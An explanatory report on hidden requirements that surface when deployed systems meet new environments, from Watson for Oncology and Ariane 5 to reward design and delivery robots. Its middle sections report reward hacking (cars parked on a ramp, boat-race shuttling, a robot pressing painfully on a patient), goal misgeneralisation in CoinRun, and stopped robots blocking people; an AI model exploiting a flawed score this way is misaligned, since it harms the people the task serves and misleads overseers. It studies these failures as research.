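# How deployment in new environments reveals requirements that developers never knew they held

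## What is an implicit requirement?

An implicit requirement is a condition that people want a computer system to meet but leave out of its instructions. The system often happens to meet the condition in the environment where it first runs, so nobody notices the omission until the system runs somewhere new and does something its developers immediately reject. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system should do, has dealt with this problem for decades. Its vocabulary also fits machine learning, where developers often guide a system with examples or a numerical score instead of written rules.

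### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology advised doctors on cancer treatment. Hospital staff typed in a patient's details, and the program returned treatments in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) and red (not recommended). Reporters from the health news outlet STAT investigated the product in 2017 and reported in Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* that the recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen physicians at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The program also searched the medical literature, but only for studies to accompany those recommendations. By 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it.

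Some of Watson's advice was useless in South Korea because the national insurance system did not cover the treatment. Researchers told a breast cancer conference there in 2017 that this was true of the treatment Watson recommended most often. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, found the same problem with stomach cancer when they compared Watson's advice for 65 patients with the decisions of their own hospital's cancer team. The team's choice matched a green option for only 27 patients (41.5%). In three of the 38 mismatches, the patient refused a drug because insurance would not pay for it. In 19, the team chose the drug S-1 alone, which is ordinary practice after stomach surgery in Korea. Watson could also omit drugs that were available locally. In a Chinese lung cancer clinic, *Real world study for the concordance between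 IBM Watson for Oncology* traced 28 mismatches to two drugs approved in China that Watson did not include because American regulators had not approved them.

Choi and colleagues cite agreement above 90% for Watson at Memorial Sloan Kettering, based on 103 breast cancer patients, but agreement varied widely elsewhere. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson and found agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. It was generally lower where hospitals had limited access to the recommended therapies.

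Much of this disagreement is over questions on which reasonable oncologists can differ. A Danish hospital dropped Watson after its doctors agreed with about a third of the advice and complained that it relied too heavily on American studies. A Memorial Sloan Kettering trainer called the cancer center's influence on Watson "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the result of long experience. It is much harder to defend ranking first a treatment that the patient cannot get. IBM did not defend this, but replied that hospitals could customise the system for drug availability and cost.

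So the missing requirement was something like "recommend the best treatment that this patient can actually obtain". The New York doctors had little reason to say it, because they taught Watson their own preferences, and doctors form their preferences among the drugs they can prescribe. The training therefore reflected availability, but not in a form that anyone could read. IBM could have written the requirement into the statement of the product's purpose, into the program as a check against a local list of drugs, or into the manual as a warning about where the advice applies. A theory of what a requirement is helps explain how these options differ.

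### The Zave and Jackson account

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the standard theory in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They begin by separating the machine, which is the computer system to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the world the machine is meant to affect. Zave later summed up the paper by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

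Descriptions of the environment then come in two moods, which the definitions in University of Waterloo's *Terminology* keep carefully apart. An indicative statement describes the environment as it is, whatever the machine does. An optative statement describes it as people would like it to be because of the machine. A requirement, R, is optative: it expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification, S, is also optative, but developers can implement it directly, because it mentions only what the machine can sense and control. Domain knowledge, K, is indicative. The three belong together in one formula:

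S, K ⊢ R

If the machine behaves as S describes and K is true of the world, then R must hold. Requirements engineers have finished their job when they can show this.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked an example through in full, a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One of the zoo's requirements is that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot enforce this directly, because it has no way of sensing an entry. It can register coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The developers therefore need some facts about turnstiles. Visitors have to push the barrier before they can enter, one push to each entry, so entries never outnumber pushes. And nobody can push a locked barrier. With those facts in K, a workable S is to keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins.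 Then

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and the requirement follows.

Suppose the zoo installs the same software on a turnstile low enough for teenagers to vault, so that people can enter without pushing. The program still counts every coin and every push, and still locks the barrier at the right moments. A programmer who checks it against S will find no fault, even though people are getting in free. The proof that led from S and K to R is still valid, but K is false at this gate, so the proof no longer guarantees R. R might even hold for a while if the visitors happen to be honest, and then nobody would learn that K was false.

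This is dangerous because of a feature that engineers otherwise want. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as giving the implementer enough to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". A company can therefore hand the programming to a contractor who has never seen the zoo. But K can also be forgotten once S exists. The next team to pick up the software inherits S as code but may never learn K.

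Watson fits the formula fairly well. The specification, S, was to rank treatments as the Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors would. The requirement, R, was that patients get the best treatment available to them. K, which connects the two, included the assumption that patients could get whatever treatment those doctors preferred. In Korea, S stayed the same, but that assumption was false.

### Ariane 5

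The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 shows the same pattern in more detail, because investigators recovered the computers and read their memory. The following account comes from the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5 used two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, to track which way the rocket was pointing. Each had gyroscopes, accelerometers and a small computer. Their design, and especially their software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One software function aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and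 did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because it seemed unwise to change software that worked.

The alignment function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer. Any value above 32,767, the largest that a 16-bit integer can hold, would trigger an error. The engineers had looked into this danger, identified seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%, and reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4, the horizontal velocity did stay low enough to avoid the error.

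Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, a value related to that velocity became too large for 16 bits, and the standby unit raised an error. The specification required the unit to report any exception, store the details and shut down the processor, and the unit did so. A fraction of a second later the active unit, running the same code, did the same and sent diagnostic data that the main computer read as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, began to break up and destroyed itself.

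| | Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R | Correct attitude data throughout the flight; a quick restart after a late hold | Correct attitude data throughout the flight |
| S | Run alignment for about 40 seconds after lift-off; convert the velocity-related number without a check; shut down on any exception | Practically the same |
| K about the trajectory | The number stays within 16 bits: true | The same assumption: false |
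| K about faults | An exception means random hardware damage in one unit, so the other still works: false, but harmless | The same assumption: false, and fatal |
| Outcome | No such failure | Both units shut down, rocket lost |

The Board attributed the shutdown rule to a culture of guarding only against random hardware failure. A spare unit is a sensible answer to that kind of failure, but it doesn't help against a design error that both units share. The assumption that faults would be random was just as false on Ariane 4, but it was never tested there because the assumption about the trajectory was true, which kept the error from occurring.

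S was inadequate for Ariane 5, and the Board was right to blame "specification and design errors". But it also noted that the supplier was "only following the specification given to it". Whether a specification is adequate depends on the K that goes with it, and here the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The Board's recommendations included adding trajectory data and identifying all the implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values it would receive.

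### Implicit requirements and judges

A requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the world where a system operates. A specification is what developers write down or encode for the system, whether as rules, a reward, a metric or a prompt. An environment assumption is something developers believe about the place of use that must be true for the system to meet the requirement. Zave and Jackson call this K, for "knowledge", but this report calls it an assumption because it may never have been checked.

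An assumption about the environment can fail even if nobody moves the system. *Gathering Requirements*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University course slides, includes the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904. The plane's software allowed reverse thrust only if its sensors indicated that the plane had landed, and one sign of landing was that the wheels were turning. On a wet runway the wheels didn't turn, so the software overrode the pilot, and the plane ran off the end.

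An implicit requirement is one that is missing from the specification but that the people responsible would endorse if someone showed them a violation. "Recommend treatments the patient can get" passes that test. "Give European studies more weight" does not, because the doctors who trained Watson would have argued. Once a violation has brought an implicit requirement into the open, it is a revealed requirement. (Whether the developers really held it beforehand, or formed it on seeing the failure, is a philosophical dispute of its own.)

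The result of the test depends heavily on the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. When Choi and colleagues also counted Watson's orange options as agreement, the agreement rate for the same 65 patients rose from 41.5% to 87.7%. At a hospital in Mongolia with no oncology specialists, doctors followed a localised version of Watson nearly 100% of the time. The manager who described this to STAT saw it as a great gain for patients who would otherwise have had only generalists, and it may well have been. But the figure is little evidence of whether the advice suited Mongolia, since nobody on the staff had the training to object. In Ariane 5's guidance units, the judge was a rule that treated any exception as a hardware failure, so two healthy computers were classed as broken.

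### Unknown knowns and unknown unknowns

Requirements sometimes go unwritten because the knowledge behind them does not reach the person who needs it. In *Unknown knowns*, Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011) add a fourth class to US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's list of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. An unknown known is knowledge that a person, such as a customer, holds but withholds from the analyst gathering requirements. They give four possible reasons: the person may expect some advantage from keeping quiet, may not realise that the knowledge is worth anything to others, may try to explain it and be unable to, or may not realise that they have it.

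People usually leave requirements unstated for innocent reasons. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues observe in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that people communicate well without spelling everything out, provided they share an understanding of what goes unsaid. For example, two oncologists in Seoul don't need to tell each other what the national insurer covers, but an engineer in another country who is building a tool for them does need to be told, and may not know to ask.

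An unknown unknown is something that nobody involved knows or has considered. Asking the right person the right question can reveal an unknown known, but no interview will reveal an unknown unknown. Korean insurance rules were plainly an unknown known if the Korean hospitals count as involved. If only IBM and its New York trainers count, the rules may have been an unknown unknown.

Ariane 5 is harder to classify. Everyone on the project wanted the guidance units to keep working in flight. Some people knew the new trajectory, and others knew that three variables were unprotected, but the Board found no sign that anyone had connected the two facts. The wish was an unknown known, too obvious to state, while the fact that defeated it was an unknown unknown, even though every piece of it was in somebody's files. Many implicit requirements combine a wish and a fact in this way, and a method that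 is good at drawing out wishes may do nothing to uncover the fact.

### Recommender systems and language-model agents

A recommender system chooses and ranks items such as videos, posts or products for each user. Its specification looks very different from Ariane's. It is typically a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the system's owners want, such as watch time in place of viewers' satisfaction. The environment assumption is that people spend longest on what they are glad to have seen, which may hold for one group of users but not another. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations developers built or tested a system on and those in which it is used.

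A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Its specification is spread across its training, its standing instructions and the user's prompt, which may be only one sentence. A model that only answers questions operates under the environment assumption that a person will read the answer before anything happens. That assumption no longer holds when the same model has a terminal, even if the prompt is unchanged.

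## Why does a requirement stay hidden until the environment changes?

Developers find out what a specification omits mainly by watching the system run, and what they see depends on where it runs. If a specification that includes a requirement and one that omits it produce the same behaviour in every situation the team tests, those tests can't reveal the omission. On Ariane 4, for example, the guidance software did not check the size of the velocity number, but it flew just as it would have with the check.

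### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues turned this observation into a mathematical problem. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program chooses actions to maximize a numerical score called the reward. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those kinds of terrain and tests it on a map that contains no others, and the robot behaves well. Later the robot runs on a map with lava, which Alice never considered, and it drives straight through the lava because that route is shorter.

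Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it, but on her training map the robot takes the same route with or without a lava penalty in its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for. They call inferring the intended reward from the written one "inverse reward design". In Zave and Jackson's terms, the robot receives some of K, the knowledge about the environment, along with S, the specification.

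The method rests on an assumption about designers: the better the behaviour a reward produces in the training environment, judged by what the designer really wants, the more likely the designer is to write that reward. Nothing follows about how the reward performs anywhere else. As a formula:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- φ(ξ) is a list of features of a route ξ, such as how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses.
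- w is a list of weights, one for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up gives the route's reward, wᵀφ(ξ).
- w̃ is the list of weights that Alice wrote (the proxy), and w\* is the list that expresses what she wants.
- M̃ is the training environment without any reward attached.
- φ̃ is the average list of features over the routes that the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃.
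- β measures Alice's skill as a designer. At zero she picks a reward at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best one.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Bayes' rule turns this around, and gives the probability that some candidate list w is what Alice wants, given what she wrote:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the robot has seen Alice's reward. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice might have written instead. Dividing by it stops a candidate from scoring well just because it assigns high reward to every possible route. Z̃ is very hard to compute because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each alternative reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation uses a random sample of rewards. Another treats the robot's training routes as if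 an expert had demonstrated them, with β acting as the number of demonstrations.

No route on the training map touches lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for Alice's reward and for every alternative in Z̃. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the calculation. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's estimate of the lava weight.

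Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to three possible lava weights, −10, 0 and +10, and these probabilities don't change. On the new map, a route across one square of lava saves 2 points compared with the detour.

| Lava weight | Probability | Value of the lava route compared with the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/3 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2 + 0 = +2 |
| +10 | 1/3 | 2 + 10 = +12 |

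A robot that takes the reward literally, with lava at 0, gains 2 points by crossing, so it crosses. A robot that maximises expected value averages the last column, gets the same +2, and also crosses. Its uncertainty makes no difference because averaging over the possible weights is the same as planning with the average weight. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −8 for crossing with 0 for the detour and takes the detour. The robot therefore needs both uncertainty and caution to stay out of the lava.

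Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inference with worst-case planning on maps they called Lavaland, counting how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. In a second version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but on the test map lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The method reduced entries into lava in both versions. It also helped when the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 noisy measurements for each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had a good chance of labeling some of the lava as target.

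This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". In the example above, suppose the unfamiliar square is really worth +10. The worst-case planner still calculates −8, takes the detour and scores 12 points less than it could have. In a city or a hospital, where most new things are harmless, such a robot might get very little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to help, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) took up that idea by asking designers about chosen environments. The method must also be able to represent what matters. If the robot records terrain only as colour values, there may be no set of weights that expresses "avoid lava", and in that case caution can't help.

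### Underspecified models

Alice's robot follows a reward that somebody wrote, but the same ambiguity arises in the many systems that learn from examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which model the developers get depends on accidents such as the random numbers used at the start of training.

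They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model, which has a transmission rate β (unrelated to Alice's β) and an average duration of infection D. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second only about 5%. Fitting the early data more closely cannot show which pair is right, so epidemiologists use outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

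D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have considered them interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The standard score was almost useless for predicting which classifiers would do better on the pixelated images. The researchers found a similar pattern in ten models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training, so a clinic with that camera could get a better or worse model by luck. Any clinic would agree that the model must work with its camera, but the usual test doesn't check this.

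### Rewards fitted to the test setting

Whereas the Lavaland experiments simulated the designer, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied real designers in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Food and water are in different corners, and the reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

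When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the corners were opposite. One participant's function gave the agent 0.5 for each step it was hungry but not thirsty. The agent did best by fetching food when it was nearby, but when food was far away, the long walk risked thirst and low reward, so the best policy was to stay at the water and never eat. The distance had been part of K, and the participant probably never realised it. The program drew a new layout for each training run, but participants tried only about four different reward functions on average, so many of them may never have seen their own fail.

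Participants also fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues examined 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that performed much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. It is hard to generalize from one grid world, but designing rewards by trial and error is common. In a survey by the same team, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight driving-research teams that described their process had done the same.

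Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because they show people writing rewards that are valid only where they have tried them. But the results also cast some doubt on its model of designers. Five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layout. The model also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, but most participants made the same mistake of judging how good each situation was in isolation and forgetting that the agent would add up rewards over time. This mistake can lead an agent to stand at the water forever.

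Language models can now write the rewards and revise them after each trial. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such methods and found that robots could score high while behaving in ways no designer would accept. In one simulation, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score for simple manipulation (0.78) but poorly for assistance to patients (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force that a video doesn't show. A requirement can therefore stay hidden even while a system violates it, if the judge cannot see the violation.

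### People and models that fill the gaps

Sometimes the environment satisfies a requirement because people in it do part of the system's job. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier, studied by other researchers, that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. When these marks appeared in photographs, the classifier could score well partly by repeating the doctor's judgment. In a clinic that uses the classifier to help make that judgment, the photographs would lack both the marks and the expertise they reflect. Retraining from another random start would not help, because the ink predicts cancer in the training photographs and any model that scores as well as possible on them will use it.

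When people make up for a requirement that a system lacks, their help is easy to overlook because they don't think of themselves as part of the system. Similarly, a Korean doctor who ignored a Watson for Oncology recommendation that insurance would not cover was applying a requirement that the software lacked.

A requirement can stay hidden because a language model meets it without being told to. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They then left some of these out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. It did so more often for format requirements (70.7%) than for requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather.

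A developer who tests such a prompt sees good behaviour and can't tell that the prompt isn't responsible for it. The difference shows when the company behind the model updates it. Unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to suffer a drop of more than 20% after an update. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 made its answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim, although the developer's prompt and the users' questions stayed the same. Writing down every requirement only partly helps, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew. Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

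### Stronger optimisation

A system can also reach unfamiliar situations without being moved to a new environment, if it becomes more capable. A weak system reaches only some of the situations its environment allows. A stronger one, optimizing the same reward in the same environment, may reach others where the reward doesn't match what the designers want.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulations. In one simulation, a program controls some of the cars joining a highway. The true aim is a short average journey, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones learned to keep their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because highway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived.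 The proxy had left out the requirement that everyone should eventually arrive, which caused no problem until the networks were capable enough to exploit the omission.

Greater capability lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, the drop came suddenly at some level of capability, so extrapolating from weaker systems would have given little warning. Greater capability did not lower the true reward for the other four proxies. In an aeroplane game, for example, better players also did better on the true reward.

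*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes will tend to produce catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. An agent that edited a power grid's software at random, for example, would struggle to get a single change accepted. The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximises that objective exactly, which no existing system does, but it explains why an agent's incompetence can hide a requirement missing from its objective.

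*SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests and graded them on another set they had not seen. Stronger models showed a smaller gap between their scores on the two sets, though never zero, apparently because they were better at working out what the tests were for. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling DeepSeek models and found that the one with additional reinforcement learning exploited flaws in its tasks substantially more often. These findings are compatible because general ability helps a model guess what people left unsaid, while training that pushes hard on a score rewards the model for finding whatever the score omits. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the training, so capability alone doesn't predict whether hidden requirements will surface.

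### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also fail in a new environment when its reward is correct there, unlike in the cases above, where the specification or the test left something out. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

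The goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" had produced the same behaviour on every training level, just as different lava weights had for Alice. In CoinRun, however, the reward was still correct on the new levels, and the ambiguity was in which goal the agent had learned from it. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

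The failure can look like partial success, because an agent that ignores coins still bumps into many of them. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. That is an easy fix for developers who already suspect that the coin's position matters, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is hard to anticipate every kind of variation that will matter later.

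### Telling four explanations apart

When a system does something unacceptable in a new environment, a missing requirement is only one possible explanation. Shah and colleagues distinguish three things that should agree: what the designers wish for, the blueprint they build from, and what the system does. If the blueprint differs from the wishes, a requirement is missing or wrong. If the behaviour differs from the blueprint, the system has either learned a different goal or been unable to follow the blueprint. The fourth possibility is that the designers' wishes have changed. Three checks, done in order, separate these explanations.

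1. Would the people responsible have rejected this behaviour in this situation before release? If they would have accepted it then, their wishes have changed.
2. Does the specification, applied to the new situation, rate the bad behaviour at least as highly as the behaviour people wanted? If so, a requirement is missing.
3. If the specification rates the bad behaviour lower, was the system capable of the right behaviour and skilfully pursuing something else? If so, it has learned another goal. If it was floundering, it failed to meet a requirement that its developers had stated.

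| Explanation | Example | Where to start the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Alice's reward rates the lava route 2 points above the detour | Add the requirement and look for related omissions |
| Stated requirement not met | A model recognises lava, tries to avoid it and misjudges the gap | Improve the system or limit its use |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The CoinRun agent skilfully runs past the coin | Vary the training environment |
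| Changed wishes | Alice wants video calls instead of restaurant dinners | Update the specification |

The second example comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which placed language models in small text-based grid worlds. On a map where the lava had moved, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava squares but wrongly calculated that it was in line with the safe gap. The reward matched the designers' intentions, so adding a rule about lava would have achieved little. In the last example, Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that books restaurants for another Alice and her friends, and keeps doing so when a pandemic makes her prefer to meet online. The broader instruction "arrange meetings the way Alice likes" would have covered both periods, so whether her wishes changed or only her circumstances depends on how generally her wishes are described.

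Misdiagnosing a failure can lead to a fix that makes it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that giving a system a better understanding of its environment should help if it is merely incompetent, but could increase the harm if it is planning towards the wrong goal.

The second check is difficult when the specification is a prompt, because a prompt doesn't give scores. Developers can instead add the suspected requirement and run the system again. Çağatan and Zhao did this with a simulated boat race in which models can collect reward by shuttling back and forth instead of completing laps. A model with no stated goal scored −9.06 on the hidden measure of real progress. When told to complete laps, it scored 21.96, out of a maximum of roughly 45. The missing instruction explains much of the failure, but not all of it. A related model that reasons at length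 before acting scored 48.42 without any instruction.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that a flawed objective and a wrongly learned goal can occur together. Sometimes the records don't show what caused a failure. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralisation, thinking that the model had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the ratings may have favoured such answers. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed. If so, the specification was inconsistent about shoplifting advice, and the second check has no clear answer.

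## What have robots revealed when moved to new places?

Robots that work among people usually slow down or stop when they meet a situation they can't handle. Developers choose this response because a stationary machine rarely hurts anyone. But it relies on the environment assumption that nobody else needs the space where the robot has stopped. That assumption has failed in hospital corridors, on kerb ramps, at fires and during a power cut. The caution that protected the simulated robot in Lavaland can therefore cause problems on a real street.

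### Hospital delivery robots

The American company Aethon makes TUG, a box-shaped robot that carries supplies such as drugs and linen around hospitals and announces its arrival out loud. In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) used ethnography, which involves observing and interviewing people in their ordinary surroundings, to study how staff in different parts of one hospital worked with the robot. Staff in post-partum units, which look after women who have just given birth, fitted it into their day, while staff in medical units resisted it.

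The robot was the same in both places, so the different results came from the wards. Mutlu and Forlizzi traced them to the patients, whose needs shaped the staff's workflow, goals and use of the corridors. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Traffic and clutter in its path also caused breakdowns. Boinot reports in *A robot as a co-worker?* that the post-natal unit always had a maintenance worker there to load the linen, because this worker had no patients to move. The robot's success there depended partly on that person.

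Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* reposts a New Scientist account that quotes some of the staff. A worker on the post-natal ward called TUG "my buddy". A nurse elsewhere threatened to kick it in the camera for announcing itself during a phone call. Some staff did kick it.

The missing requirement was roughly "don't interrupt people who are doing something urgent". TUG couldn't detect whether anyone was busy and behaved the same way everywhere, which did no harm on a calm ward. By February 2010 Aethon was using the findings to improve the robot, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010).

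A requirement can be hard to meet even when developers know about it. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that the founders of Diligent Robotics started their company in 2017 on the idea that robots could manage busy hallways and be "socially intelligent". A healthcare system in Tacoma, Washington, introduced 14 of the company's Moxi robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. Nurses called the robots annoying and complained that they got in the way, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, although administrators also had financial objections.

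In 2016 a Danish hospital installed mobile robots to haul heavy carts of cutlery through its basement and spare the kitchen staff the work. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, interviewed 26 employees and watched two of the robots at work. Manufacturers had developed such robots for industrial sites, where people can arrange the floor around them. The hospital basement had narrow corridors full of pedestrians, cyclists and porters driving trucks. A robot stopped whenever its sensors detected something too close, and if somebody had left a box in its way, it could stand there until its battery ran down.

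The hospital and the robots' developers marked out robot lanes at the junctions. This didn't work because the robots still had to leave their lanes to avoid people and objects. The markings mostly raised the staff's expectations. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers in the study did the robots' jobs themselves. Some porters, who gained nothing from the robots and couldn't get past them, switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The hospital had bought the robots to help one group, but they exposed a requirement that mattered most to another, which was that everyone else must still be able to work. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup note that the hospital ran no pilot, which might have revealed this requirement earlier.

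### Sidewalk robots and wheelchair users

Outdoors, a robot shares space with people who may have no connection with the organisation that runs it. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road near the campus. A Starship Technologies delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp at the far side, which left her stuck in the road. The university paused its trial of the robots.

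A careful pedestrian waits at the kerb, and most people can step around a small robot that does the same. The developers' assumption was therefore true of nearly everyone the robot met, but someone in a wheelchair needs the ramp itself. Any developer would immediately accept the requirement "never block the only way off the road", but a test on a street without wheelchair users wouldn't reveal it. Pausing the trial protected people on one campus. A lasting fix would require the robots to recognise ramps and wait somewhere else.

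*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) describes the "accommodation work" that people in the street do for delivery robots. In Ackerman's case, the person in the robot's way couldn't do this work.

### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

In 2023 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran robotaxis (driverless taxis) in San Francisco. By August that year the city's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by the cars, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Cars had blocked crews on their way to emergencies, stopped at fire station entrances, driven into the middle of operations, and hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment. Neither company disclosed its own count, so outsiders could not work out how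 often this happened.

On an ordinary street, lane markings and signals show where a car may go. At a fire, hoses and parked engines change the road within minutes, and a firefighter's wave overrides a green light. The developers certainly knew that cars must make way for fire engines, but they hadn't written down which stretch of road a crew will need next, or that a car standing still in it is as bad as one driving through.

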